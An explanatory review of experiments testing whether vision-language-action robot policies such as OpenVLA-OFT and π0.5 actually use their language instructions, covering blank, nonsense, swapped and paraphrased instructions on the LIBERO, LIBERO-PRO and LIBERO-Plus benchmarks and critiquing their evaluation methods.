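# Blank, nonsense and swapped instruction tests of vision-language-action robot policies

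## The policies, the benchmark and the ways of altering an instruction

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and usually some readings of the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. It outputs small movements of the arm and gripper. Engineers build these policies so that one network can carry out many tasks, with the instruction selecting among them. But if the images alone were enough to predict the robot's actions in training, a policy can complete the task without using the instruction. Since October 2025, several research groups have tested for this by deleting, garbling or swapping the instruction, leaving the scene unchanged, and recording what the robot does.

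### How a policy is built and trained

A VLA policy usually begins as a vision-language model, a network trained on very large collections of images and text to answer questions about pictures. Its developers then train it further on recordings of robots (fine-tuning), so that it outputs movements instead of words. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes this process for a model that much later work has used as its starting point. Two image encoders turn patches of the camera picture into vectors, and a small network called a projector maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then processes the patches and the instruction together. An action has seven dimensions: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. The developers divided each dimension into 256 bins and replaced the 256 least used entries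 in the model's vocabulary with these bins. The model still predicts the next vocabulary entry, but the entries it predicts now represent parts of a movement.

A policy π(a | o, l) is a probability distribution over actions a given an observation o and an instruction l. The policy learns by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, which produces a long series of pairs (o_t, a_t), one for each time step t, all with the same instruction l. Training then adjusts the network to make the average of a loss L(π(· | o_t, l), a_t) small, where L measures how far the network's prediction is from the person's action. This objective has no term that directly encourages the network to use l, so where the images already determine the recorded action, a network that ignores l can do just as well.

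Five policies recur in the experiments:

- OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, learned from 970,000 robot episodes and outputs one action per call.
- OpenVLA-OFT is a faster variant. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, replaced the bins with continuous numbers and had the network produce eight actions in one pass.
- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a vision-language model to a separate "action expert" of 300 million parameters, for 3.3 billion in all. As *π0* (2024) explains, it generates actions by flow matching, which starts from random noise and shifts it step by step towards a plausible movement.
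- π0.5 builds on π0. The version that *π0.5* (2025) describes outputs 50 actions at a time.
- GR00T N1.7, from the chip maker NVIDIA, belongs to a family of open models aimed mainly at humanoid robots, and it too couples a vision-language model to a separate network for actions.

Some studies also cover smaller models. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), for instance, includes X-VLA, with 0.9 billion parameters, and SmolVLA, with 450 million.

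An action chunk is a short sequence of actions from a single call to the policy. OpenVLA-OFT executes all eight actions of a chunk before it takes in a new image, so it cannot correct itself within the chunk. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 13 calls in OpenVLA-OFT's successful episodes on one group of tasks. Each call includes the same instruction.

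### The LIBERO benchmark

Most of the tests take place in LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm at a table or kitchen counter. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*LIBERO*, 2023) built it to study how a robot that learns tasks one after another carries knowledge from old tasks to new ones. People controlled the arm remotely to record 50 demonstrations of each task. VLA researchers have since settled on 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten, which *DIVA* (2026) describes as the standard split.

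In LIBERO-Spatial the robot always has to put a black bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies one by its position, as in "pick up the black bowl on the stove and place it on the plate". LIBERO-Object varies the object to fetch. One instruction is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and others name the ketchup, the milk or the butter. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same places for all ten tasks and varies what the robot should do with them, as in "turn on the stove" or "put the wine bottle on the rack". LIBERO-Long has tasks with several stages, such as "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it".

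Each task is stored in a text file with separate entries for the instruction, the starting positions of the objects and the goal. For the task "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the goal entry requires the top drawer to be open and the bowl to be inside it. The simulator evaluates this success check using only the positions of drawers and bowls, so a tester can change the instruction with or without changing the check. All the tests of altered instructions rely on this separation.

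The usual evaluation runs the policy on the tasks of the training set, with the training instructions word for word. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this overlap formally. A test task has the same instruction, surroundings, objects and success check as a training task, and differs only in where the objects start. In one drawer task, the bowl starts somewhere inside a square just five centimetres wide. High scores under these conditions are therefore weak evidence that a policy follows its instructions, since it could earn much of its score by recognising the scene. Kim and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT averages 97.1% over the four LIBERO suites, against 76.5% for the original OpenVLA and 94.2% for π0.

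The number of instructions is also small. Many released versions of OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT were trained on one suite each, so their last stage of training included only ten instructions. Others, including the OpenVLA-OFT version in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), were trained on all four suites together, for a total of forty. With so few fixed instructions, each can serve merely as a task label. Liu and colleagues had already found that their policies learned no better from representations of the full sentences than from representations of bare task numbers. Those policies were much smaller networks without the pretraining of a VLA policy, so the finding is only a hint. Kim and colleagues gave more closely related evidence, reporting that policies on a real two-armed robot relied on accidental regularities in the images and neglected the instruction. They added a mechanism that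 scales and shifts the visual features according to the instruction, but only for that robot and not for the LIBERO policies.

### How much the sentence has to add

The suites differ greatly in how much a policy needs its instruction. This need can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If T is the task and o is the first camera image, the instruction has to resolve the uncertainty about T that remains once o is known, written H(T | o).

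In Goal, the first image is practically the same for all ten tasks. The tasks occur equally often, so the image leaves all ten equally likely. The remaining uncertainty about the task is H(T | o) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which only the instruction can resolve. The same is true for a policy trained on all forty tasks, because the scene shows that the task comes from Goal but not which of the ten it is.

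In Object, a trained policy needs almost no information from the instruction to choose the target. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found that each Object scene contains its own target and five objects that other tasks in the suite ask for. A person seeing a scene for the first time would have six candidates and would need log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits to choose. But each target comes with its own arrangement of distractors, and the robot fetched the same object in all 50 demonstrations with that arrangement. Once a network has learned the ten arrangements, H(T | o) is close to zero. The instruction is redundant because of how the designers paired scenes with tasks, and a dataset that asked for each of the six objects in every scene would remove the redundancy.

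In the Spatial tasks, the instruction can supply at most one bit of information, because the destination is always the plate and the robot only has to choose between two bowls. The bowls' positions mostly determine that choice. *AxisGuide* (2026) marks a typical region for the target bowl in each of the ten tasks, and the demonstrations place the bowl near that region. The instruction adds information only to the extent that tasks that look alike at the start require different bowls. Xie and Alanwar treat the instruction here as redundant by construction. Most Long tasks have their own scenes, so the instruction adds little there either.

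These figures describe what an ideal learner would need. An actual network may depend on an instruction it could do without, or fail to use one it needs, and only experiments can show which. The figures apply most strictly to the start of an episode, because once the arm is halfway to the stove, the camera image alone narrows down the task.

### Four altered instructions

A blank instruction replaces the sentence with an empty string, but the prompt may still contain other text. OpenVLA-OFT embeds the instruction in fixed wording, and *When Vision Overrides Language* kept that wording when it supplied empty instructions. The same paper went further with π0 and π0.5, removing the language input altogether and training versions of them on images alone.

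A nonsense instruction is a string without meaning. Zhou and colleagues used "xxx" and "fdsgfdsgsd"; Xie and Alanwar replaced the letters of the real sentence at random. A generic instruction such as "do something" is grammatical but names no object or end state. All three remove the information about the task, but the policy never saw such strings in its LIBERO training, which makes a success hard to interpret. A policy that still completes the task may always ignore language, or it may normally use the instruction and fall back on a habit when the text is unusable. Li and colleagues make this objection to blank instructions specifically.

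Their remedy is the swapped instruction, a valid instruction from another task given in an unchanged scene. It is fluent and the policy saw it in training, so a failure to understand the words is less likely to explain the policy's behavior. However, the other task may be impossible in that scene. Li and colleagues paired each task with the one five places later in its suite and compared the task files. In Goal, every swap was possible. In Object, four of the ten swaps named something that was not on the table, and in Long, no swap was possible.

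The sources count Spatial swaps differently. Li and colleagues list all ten as executable, because the bowl and the plate that the other task's goal requires are present. Xie and Alanwar list none as valid, because the ten tasks share one goal and differ only in where objects start. Xie and Alanwar's count is the safer guide to what a Spatial swap can show, because a swapped instruction may refer to the bowl on the stove in a scene where no bowl is on the stove, leaving the policy no correct way to follow it.

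### Two ways to score a swap

Suppose a LIBERO-Object scene was made for the task "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket" and also contains a carton of milk. The tester instead tells the policy to pick up the milk and place it in the basket. The tester can score the result with the original task's success check, which tests whether the soup is in the basket, or with the new task's check, which tests whether the milk is. A test that changes both the named target and the success check is a goal replacement.

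| What the robot puts in the basket | Scored by the scene's own task (soup) | Scored by the newly named task (milk) |
|---|---|---|
| The soup | success | failure |
| The milk | failure | success |
| Neither | failure | failure |

Under either rule, a success is easy to interpret, but a failure is harder. Soup in the basket shows that the policy did not need the right instruction to fetch the soup. Milk in the basket is good evidence that the instruction had an effect, since everything else about the scene pointed to the soup. When the soup check fails, the robot may have fetched the milk as asked, or the conflicting instruction may have disrupted it so that it fetched nothing. When the milk check fails, the robot may have taken the soup regardless of the instruction, or it may have reached for the milk and missed, because in training it fetched milk only from the places where milk stands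 in the milk scenes. A low score after a goal replacement therefore does not distinguish ignoring the instruction from failing to carry it out in an unfamiliar arrangement, so Li and colleagues keep the original check in their own test.

Xie and Alanwar avoid the choice by having their simulator evaluate every task's success check at every step, end the episode as soon as one holds and record which one it was. This distinguishes the three rows of the table. Ending the episode at the first success also prevents later movements from changing the result. With only the milk check running, a robot that has delivered the soup keeps moving until the time limit, 280 steps in Object, and might still knock or carry the milk into the basket.

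A blank instruction names no new task, so only the scene's own success check applies, and the meaning of a success depends on the suite. In Object, a policy can succeed every time by recognising the arrangement, but in Goal it cannot tell which of the ten tasks the tester has in mind, so a success is a coincidence. A policy that always turned on the stove when given a blank instruction in Goal would score 100% on that task, 0% on the other nine and 10% on the suite.

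## LIBERO-PRO: nonsense instructions and missing objects

In October 2025 Zhou and colleagues released LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes LIBERO's objects, layouts, instructions and surroundings and measures how well policies still perform. They also showed several demonstrations in which a robot carried on as before although its instruction or target had changed. They concluded that high LIBERO scores reflect "rote memorization of action sequences and environment layouts". The scores with moved objects give this some support, at least for OpenVLA and π0. The evidence about language is much weaker, partly because the released code can give a policy the original instruction in a test that calls for a new one.

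### The demonstrations

The nonsense test uses one task from Object, "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". The policy completed the task with this instruction and with a rewording, "grab the salad dressing and set it in the basket". It also put the dressing in the basket when the researchers replaced the instruction with a meaningless string ("xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd"). They show this in a series of pictures and give no success rate. They believe the policy ignores the words and relies on what it sees and on memorized movements.

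LIBERO-PRO calls the policy only "the VLA model". The project site, the *LIBERO PRO Webpage* (2025), does not name the policy beside the demonstration, but a separate set of case studies there includes one labelled "OpenVLA in LIBERO-OBJECT". OpenVLA is therefore only a reasonable guess.

The pictures are limited evidence because in the Object suite the arrangement of the scene already reveals the task. They show that this policy could do the task without a usable instruction, but one task in this suite cannot establish whether the policy also ignores instructions it can use. Xie and Alanwar later tested scrambled instructions and counted the successes.

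Zhou and colleagues also kept the instruction the same and changed the object. When they replaced the salad dressing with a similar-looking one from outside the training set, the policy still succeeded. When they replaced it with alphabet soup, so that the object named in the instruction was missing, the robot made the same movement and grasped the soup. They took this as a sign that the policy follows a fixed path without identifying the object it grasps.

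The soup result is good evidence that the policy did not check the object against the instruction before grasping. It is weaker evidence that the policy follows a fixed path, because a policy that uses the camera to reach for whatever is in the usual place would also have taken the soup. The policy also had no correct response to draw on, since its training recordings contain no example of a robot holding still because the named object is absent.

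The displacement test comes closer to distinguishing a policy that follows a fixed path from one that steers by camera. In the Object tasks, the target starts away from its usual place along one of two table axes, at five distances from 0.1 to 0.5 "units". OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero success once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units. π0.5 kept some success up to 0.4 units, then also dropped to zero.

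Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, found from the released files that 0.1 units is 7 centimetres, which puts the two limits at 14 and 28 cm. They also ran π0.5 again, with 200 episodes at each distance. It succeeded every time with the target in its usual place, in 91 to 92% of episodes at 7 cm and in about 60% at 14 cm. At 21 cm it succeeded in 39.5% of episodes along one axis and 18.5% along the other. About one episode in ten succeeded at 28 cm, and none did at 35 cm. Some of the 35 cm placements were impossible for any policy, because the target started beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks along one axis, and the basket was off the table in four along the other. But π0.5 also failed every 35 cm episode that was possible, so the impossible placements do not explain its 0% success rate at that distance.

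The π0.5 figures do not fit a policy that only repeats stored movements, which would reach for the usual place and close its gripper well short of a target 14 cm away. π0.5 delivered the target in more than half of its runs. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that π0.5 followed a target displaced by 10 cm in 25 of 30 runs. π0.5 must therefore use the camera to correct its reach, at least over moderate distances. OpenVLA and π0 fit the memorization account better, but their scores of zero do not prove it, since a policy might aim at the right object and still fail because it never practised grasping in that part of the table.

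Zhou and colleagues also tested an instruction that combined two familiar tasks. The policy could put the bowl on the stove or turn on the stove when told to do either one. When one instruction asked for both, it failed consistently, and its movements resembled those in its training data. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a failure to understand tasks, and it does show that the policy could not combine what it had learned. But both single tasks belong to Goal, where all tasks share a starting scene, so if the robot did different things there, the instruction must have caused the difference.

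### The five perturbations and their scores

The benchmark applies its changes, which it calls perturbations, one at a time:

- The object perturbation alters an object's color, size or general appearance.
- The position perturbation makes objects trade places. According to Singh and Kanjilal, two to four objects exchange their starting regions. This is a different test from the graded displacement, which moves only the target and exists only for Object.
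- The semantic perturbation paraphrases the instruction.
- The task perturbation asks for something else, for instance the butter instead of the mug, and rewrites the success check to match. It is a goal replacement.
- The environment perturbation moves the task to another work surface.

Each policy attempts each of a suite's ten tasks 50 times, so a suite score covers 500 episodes. The table gives each policy's mean percentage score across the four suites, for the three policies that Zhou and colleagues tested first.

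| Policy | Unchanged | Object | Position | Paraphrase | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97 | 93 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 68 |
| π0 | 92 | 91 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 39 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 96 | 21 | 96 | 1 | 53 |

The "OpenVLA" in these results is almost certainly OpenVLA-OFT. The benchmark's instructions for testing OpenVLA use the OpenVLA-OFT code, and the 97% score on unchanged tasks matches the average that Kim and colleagues reported for OpenVLA-OFT. The original model's average is much lower.

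π0.5 owes its lead to the position test. On Goal it scored 38%, against 0 for both OpenVLA and π0, and on the other suites it scored between 8% and 20%. The 38% does not mean that π0.5 had roughly a one-in-three chance on each task. It succeeded in 88 to 98% of episodes on four of the ten tasks, such as putting the cream cheese in the bowl, and never on the other six. In Object it managed the barbecue sauce every time and failed completely on seven of the ten targets. Whatever π0.5 does when objects trade places, it does consistently for a given layout, and an average over ten tasks hides this.

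Exchanging objects' positions is also harder than displacement in one respect, because another object may now be where the target was. In Singh and Kanjilal's runs, π0.5 delivered the target in only 19.5% of the Object episodes with exchanged positions, compared with 60% at a displacement of 14 cm. The comparison is rough because the distances differ between the two tests, but it suggests that π0.5 can reach for a target in a new place and has trouble choosing it when another object occupies the old one.

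The environment scores deserve less weight because, according to the benchmark's documentation, changing the surroundings sometimes makes the objects on the table move at random, for unknown reasons. OpenVLA's scores are correspondingly odd, at 98% on Goal and 0% on Object.

In November 2025, Zhou and colleagues released the complete LIBERO-PRO task files and asked earlier users to replace two code files. Their leaderboard now covers three more policies, which also score close to zero on the position test. X-VLA reaches 8 to 10% on the task perturbation in three suites, the best result there.

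### The instruction that reached the policy

A fault in the evaluation code undermines the zeros for changed tasks, which would otherwise look like the strongest evidence in the benchmark that policies ignore instructions. LIBERO-PRO writes the new instruction into the task file, but the code that loads a task takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. With the usual evaluation programs, the policy therefore receives the old instruction while the simulator evaluates the new success check. A policy that followed instructions perfectly would fetch the mug named in the old instruction and score zero, because the new check requires the butter.

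Chen and colleagues report that the benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault and recommend reading the instruction from the task file rather than the file name. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which instruction each published entry had used, but they cite a re-evaluation of π0.5, posted in a discussion on the project's code repository, that compared both methods. With the instruction from the file name, π0.5 completed 4% of the changed tasks, and its total score was within one point of the published total. With the instruction from the task file, it completed 26% of the changed tasks.

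Chen and colleagues made the correction in their own tests of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The table shows their results on changed tasks alongside the published ones, in per cent.

| Suite | π0.5, published | π0.5, corrected | GR00T N1.7, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 53.0 | 51.4 |
| Object | 1 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Goal | 0 | 21.2 | 10.0 |
| Long | 1 | 17.0 | 10.2 |

The corrected scores are still far below the 92 to 99% that π0.5 reached on the unchanged tasks in the same tests, so a serious weakness remains. Chen and colleagues also showed that the new tasks in Object are feasible. Their program, which reads the target's name from the instruction and is given the true positions of all objects, succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, compared with 11% for π0.5. The low Object score is better evidence than the published zeros that π0.5 follows instructions poorly in that suite, though some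 failures may be attempts that reached for the new target and missed.

The fault may also affect the nonsense demonstration. If the researchers wrote "xxx" into the task file and loaded it in the usual way, the policy received the ordinary sentence about the salad dressing. Its unchanged behavior would then not be evidence of how it handles nonsense.

### Paraphrases and the memorization claim

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues list task instructions among the four things they change and report that performance then collapses to 0.0%, which suggests that policies are extremely sensitive to wording. But they also write that the models' outputs "remain unchanged" under corrupted instructions and even meaningless tokens, which suggests that wording makes no difference.

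Their figures show no severe sensitivity to paraphrase. Among the three original policies, the largest drop in any suite is eight points, from 98% to 90% for π0 on Object. OpenVLA gains three points on Long. The zeros all come from other perturbations, mainly of position and task.

The same fault affects the published paraphrase scores, so they cannot show that policies are stable under paraphrasing either. A policy that receives the original sentence in both tests should score about the same in both. π0's results on Long look suspiciously like this. Its scores with and without paraphrasing are identical in nine of the ten tasks, including the 22% for putting two moka pots on the stove.

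The corrected tests do show that π0.5 tolerates rewording. Chen and colleagues measured a 94.6% success rate on the Goal suite with paraphrased instructions, against 96.4% with the original ones. On the other three suites, the two rates differed by one point or less. GR00T N1.7 lost at most about five points on any suite.

On Goal, this stability is evidence that the policy uses language. A policy that ignored its instruction could succeed in only about one episode in ten, so to reach 94.6%, π0.5 must extract the task from the reworded sentence. It may do so by matching the sentence to the nearest training instruction, which would be enough for a paraphrase without requiring it to understand new requests.

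A further test by Chen and colleagues fits this reading. When they changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, π0.5 carried out a different task from its training set in 21 of 30 runs, and the task originally paired with the instruction in only seven. It never carried out the new instruction. The robot repeated movements from training, as the memorization claim predicts, but the change in wording affected which ones it made.

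## LIBERO-Plus: blank instructions and replaced targets

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) published *LIBERO-Plus* in the same month as LIBERO-PRO. They tested ten policies on a much larger set of altered LIBERO tasks, changing one thing at a time: the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the image noise, the object layout or the wording of the instruction. They generated 500 variants per suite for each type of change, 14,000 in all, then cut the set to 10,030, mainly by removing variants that most policies solved. In the abstract they conclude that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely". Their experiments support this for OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite, but their scores on the Goal suite contradict it, and the original OpenVLA does badly on every suite when the wording changes.

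### The effect of new wording

A language model rewrote the instructions in three ways, which Fei and colleagues illustrate with the task "push the plate to the front of the stove". A "distraction" rewrite adds irrelevant context, such as "before turning on the burner". A "common sense" rewrite replaces the names of objects with descriptions, so the plate becomes "the flat surface used for holding food" and the stove "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment". This example also omits the front of the stove, which is part of the task. A "reasoning chain" rewrite is meant to change how much reasoning the instruction requires, but the example only asks the robot to make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove.

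Rewording the instructions lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second-smallest drop among the seven changes. The table gives the drops in percentage points. The averages for the other six changes are calculated from the ten policies' scores. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs compressed action tokens.

| Change | Average of ten policies | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
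|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 75.4 | 37.4 | 78.4 | 19.1 |
| Starting pose | 60 | 72.4 | 59.9 | 87.6 | 60.7 |
| Image noise | 40 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| Object layout | 30 | 44.9 | 20.0 | 23.8 | 15.2 |
| Lighting | 30 | 72.1 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Instruction wording | 25 | 49.7 | 15.6 | 33.2 | 22.2 |
| Background | 23 | 51.2 | 4.7 | 15.7 | 17.8 |

Wording ranks low partly because the results are averaged across models. New wording cut OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 26.8%, but most other changes hurt it even more. Wording was the third most damaging change for π0 and the second for π0-FAST. It hurt OpenVLA-OFT much less, though still more than new lighting and backgrounds did.

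Fei and colleagues concentrate on OpenVLA-OFT, whose performance they describe as barely affected by rewording. They consider three explanations: the policy may understand language well enough to cope with rewording, it may match a few keywords to a task, or it may make little use of the instruction and work from the images. They reject the keyword explanation without a further experiment because the common-sense rewrites replace the keywords and success still hardly falls. They use two new tests to decide between the other explanations. A policy that understands its instruction should fail when the instruction is blank, and it should fetch a different object when the instruction names one.

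### Keywords on the Goal suite

The argument against keywords depends on a score that combines all four suites. The supplement to the conference version of *LIBERO-Plus* (2026) breaks the scores down by suite. These are the success rates, in per cent, with rewritten instructions on the final benchmark.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 27.7 | 21.0 | 21.5 | 22.2 |
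| OpenVLA-OFT, one suite each | 80.5 | 99.0 | 53.2 | 87.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all four suites | 92.7 | 98.5 | 47.6 | 88.3 |
| π0 | 58.8 | 70.0 | 39.3 | 68.4 |
| π0-FAST | 84.2 | 71.5 | 47.3 | 43.6 |

With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT is almost perfect on Object, where the scene is enough to identify the task, but succeeds only about half the time on Goal, where the policy needs the instruction. Seven of the ten policies score lowest on Goal. Rewording therefore lowers success considerably when a policy needs the instruction, but averaging Goal with the other three suites makes the effect look smaller. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) points to a similar contrast between LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para, a benchmark of paraphrases, where rewording substantially lowered success on Goal.

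Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a closer test of the keyword explanation in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*. They trained their own versions of π0 and π0.5 and compared several kinds of rewritten instructions on Goal. With close synonyms, as in "Move the wine bottle onto the cabinet top", π0 succeeded in 91.4% of episodes and π0.5 in 95.0%. With common-sense descriptions, in which the bottle becomes a "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks", π0 fell to 7.4% and π0.5 to 30.4%. Keyword matching predicts this drop. A policy that ignored the instruction would have done equally badly with both rewrites, and a policy with a good command of English should have coped better with the descriptions than these did. The descriptions are clumsy, so their obscurity may explain some of the drop.

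Training on reworded instructions helped less than one might expect. Fei and colleagues further trained the four-suite version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful episodes, which included altered camera views, lighting and backgrounds as well as rewritten instructions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under changed camera viewpoints, but only from 47.6% to 55.1% with rewritten instructions on Goal.

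### Blank instructions

Fei and colleagues tested the policies with a blank instruction on all four suites. They report that OpenVLA-OFT's success rate stayed about the same on Object and fell significantly only on Long. They suggest that long tasks depend more on guidance from the instruction, and conclude that the policy has degenerated into something closer to a "Vision-Action" model.

The Object result is credible because the scene identifies the target. But if the instruction was really blank, OpenVLA-OFT cannot have kept most of its success on Goal, where it would do the task being tested only about one time in ten. It could exceed 10% only by completing several tasks in an episode or by using tiny differences between the starting scenes.

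Tests with translated instructions confirm that the Goal suite should suffer most. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) reports results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO instructions translated into nine languages, including Chinese, Arabic and French. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.9% in English to between 6.4% and 15.2% on Goal, close to chance, and from 94.5% to between 65.0% and 84.4% on Long. π0.5 followed the same pattern, with 11.4% to 16.8% on Goal and 70.8% to 77.6% on Long. Translated instructions are not equivalent to blank ones, and some share words with the English, but both policies largely lost the ability to tell which Goal task to do and still completed most Long tasks.

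The proposed reason for the loss on Long is also doubtful. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) counts nine different scenes for the ten Long tasks in its analysis of the LIBERO task files, so the scene usually identifies the task, and having more steps does not make the instruction more necessary. Long may well have lost some success under blank instructions, as it did under translation, perhaps because unfamiliar text disrupts a policy more over a longer episode, but the claim that "only" Long did is wrong. Most likely, the sentence names Long instead of Goal or omits Goal, although a fault that let the original instruction through on Goal would also explain the result.

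Other policies lose far more than OpenVLA-OFT does on Object. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, a blank instruction reduced π0's average over LIBERO from 94.15% to 25.2%, and π0.5's from 95.15% to 50.05%. Blank text therefore changes what both policies do, yet Zhan and colleagues cite LIBERO-Plus as evidence of a pervasive "instruction blindness". The averages don't separate the loss due to missing task information from the loss due to an unusual input, the empty string.

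A detail of their proposed remedy suggests that the strangeness matters a good deal. Let s(a | o, l) be the score that the network gives to action a, given the observation o and the instruction l, and let ∅ stand for an empty instruction. The remedy amplifies the effect of the instruction by replacing the usual score with

s(a | o, ∅) + γ [s(a | o, l) − s(a | o, ∅)], where γ > 1.

When the instruction is blank, the two terms in the brackets are equal, so the amplification has no effect and the formula reduces to the ordinary score for a blank instruction. Yet the versions with this remedy scored 63.4% (π0) and 70.5% (π0.5) under blank instructions, well above the unmodified policies. The improvement must have another source, presumably training that included empty instructions. If so, much of the original drop in score was a reaction to unfamiliar input, as Li and colleagues' objection to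 blank instructions would predict, and the images contained enough information for many of the tasks.

### Asking for butter and getting soup

In the second test, goal replacement, Fei and colleagues made another object in the same scene the target. They used the Object suite because the mismatch between instruction and behavior was most pronounced there. In one place they call the suite "layout", which is not a LIBERO suite, but they identify it as Object in the supplement.

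Success fell almost to zero, and the fall was especially steep for OpenVLA-OFT, which had started from a high score. A low score could also mean that the robot reached for the new target and missed, so the recorded episodes matter more than the score. The supplement shows five of them:

| Scene made for | Object requested | Object the robot put in the basket |
|---|---|---|
| alphabet soup | butter | alphabet soup |
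| alphabet soup | butter | alphabet soup |
| butter | tomato sauce | butter |
| chocolate pudding | salad dressing | chocolate pudding |
| cream cheese | milk | cream cheese |

In each of these episodes the robot completed the old task rather than attempting the new one and failing. Fei and colleagues report that this happened in nearly all the episodes they inspected. They infer that the apparent robustness to new wording came from ignoring the instruction, not from understanding it. For Object this is a strong argument, and better evidence than the blank test, because every instruction here was an ordinary sentence about an object on the table. Li and colleagues independently support the result, finding that OpenVLA-OFT still fetched the scene's own target in 96% of Object episodes when the instruction named a different one.

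The test tells us less about how well a policy could follow instructions under other conditions. Butter, tomato sauce, salad dressing and milk are all targets of other Object tasks, so a policy trained on the suite has fetched every one of them, although Fei and colleagues describe the test as one with "OOD objects", meaning objects outside the training distribution. Only the combination of name and scene is new. The two never disagreed in training, so nothing established which the policy should follow when they conflict. The episodes show that it follows the scene in this suite, but not that it is unable to use a name when the scene leaves the choice open. A parallel test on Goal would have addressed that.

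A count of how often the robot chose each object would also have been more useful than five examples. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark built on a different simulator, records which candidate object the robot first moves by at least five centimetres, separately from whether it completes the task.

### Distractors, moved targets and black images

The visual tests are relevant to what a policy does after it has chosen a target. Fei and colleagues changed the layout in two separate ways. They either added unfamiliar objects, drawn from 416 types, or moved and rotated the target while preserving any spatial relation mentioned in the instruction, such as being next to the cookie box.

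Adding objects lowered success only slightly for π0, π0-FAST, UniVLA, WorldVLA and RIPT-VLA (a version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra reinforcement learning). Fei and colleagues first take this to mean that the policies have learned to focus on the right object. But extra objects elsewhere on the table also wouldn't affect a policy that reached for a remembered place without recognizing anything.

Moving the target hurt performance much more. UniVLA lost 60.9 points over the two kinds of layout change together, so moved targets must account for most of its loss. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on memorized positions rather than the object's identity. Their result fits that conclusion, but a robot may also reach the right place and then fail to grasp an object that now lies at a different angle. The graded displacements in LIBERO-PRO isolate position better, and in those tests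 π0.5 did follow a target over moderate distances.

To find out why some policies tolerated changes in lighting, Fei and colleagues also replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell nearly to zero when every camera was blacked out. When only the third-person camera was blacked out, leaving the wrist camera working, three policies had success rates of 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3%. The close view from the wrist is evidently enough for a large share of the tasks, and it changes less when the lighting changes. OpenVLA, NORA and WorldVLA, which have no wrist camera, lost 50 to 72 percentage points under new lighting.

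The near-zero scores with black images count against the paper's closing statement that some models execute "a bare memorization of the trajectory" without relying on visual feedback, though not decisively. A policy that only replayed a stored movement would need to know only which movement to make, and it could have got that from the intact instruction. But black frames are as unlike a policy's training data as an empty instruction is, so they may disrupt even behavior that depends very little on the images. A more revealing test would have combined the two changes, blacking out the third-person camera and also blanking or swapping the instruction. If a policy normally takes its task from the scene but uses the instruction when the main view is gone, its success would fall much further in this test than with black frames alone.

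### Do the policies ignore language completely?

The original OpenVLA is the clearest counterexample to the claim. The rewritten instructions left its images unchanged, so the change in text must have caused the loss of 49.7 points. It scored 21.0% on Object, where a policy that ignored its instruction would have lost nothing. OpenVLA may still understand its instructions poorly. It failed on most rewrites that kept the meaning, which suggests that it depends heavily on the exact sentences from its training. That is a different problem from ignoring language and needs a different remedy.

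The supplement also describes a failure in which wording may have affected the robot's choice of target. A rewritten instruction called the target a dark-colored dish, and the robot went for the cookies. The robot might have made this mistake anyway, so this single episode is only weak evidence that the words sometimes matter.

Fei and colleagues do not apply their explanation consistently. In an experiment with a real robot that picks up cookies, rewritten instructions lowered average success from 66.7% to 46.7%, a smaller drop than any other change caused. The scores move in steps of 20 points, which suggests only about five attempts per condition. Here they attribute the limited effect of wording to diverse training data and robust representations. This explanation is close to the first of their three hypotheses, which they had rejected for the simulated tasks.

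*LIBERO-Plus* appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. In the abstract of that version, Fei and colleagues no longer write that models ignore language. Their project page still has the heading "Language Instructions are Largely Ignored", but they limit the blank-instruction result there to "some models".

The benchmark's task counts allow a rough check on the claim. Of its 1,537 tasks with rewritten instructions, 410 belong to the Goal suite. A policy that ignored every instruction would score 76% if it solved all 1,127 tasks in the other three suites by recognizing the scene, and one in ten of the Goal tasks. This is a generous upper bound, but it shows that a policy could get a respectable language score on LIBERO-Plus while making almost no use of language.

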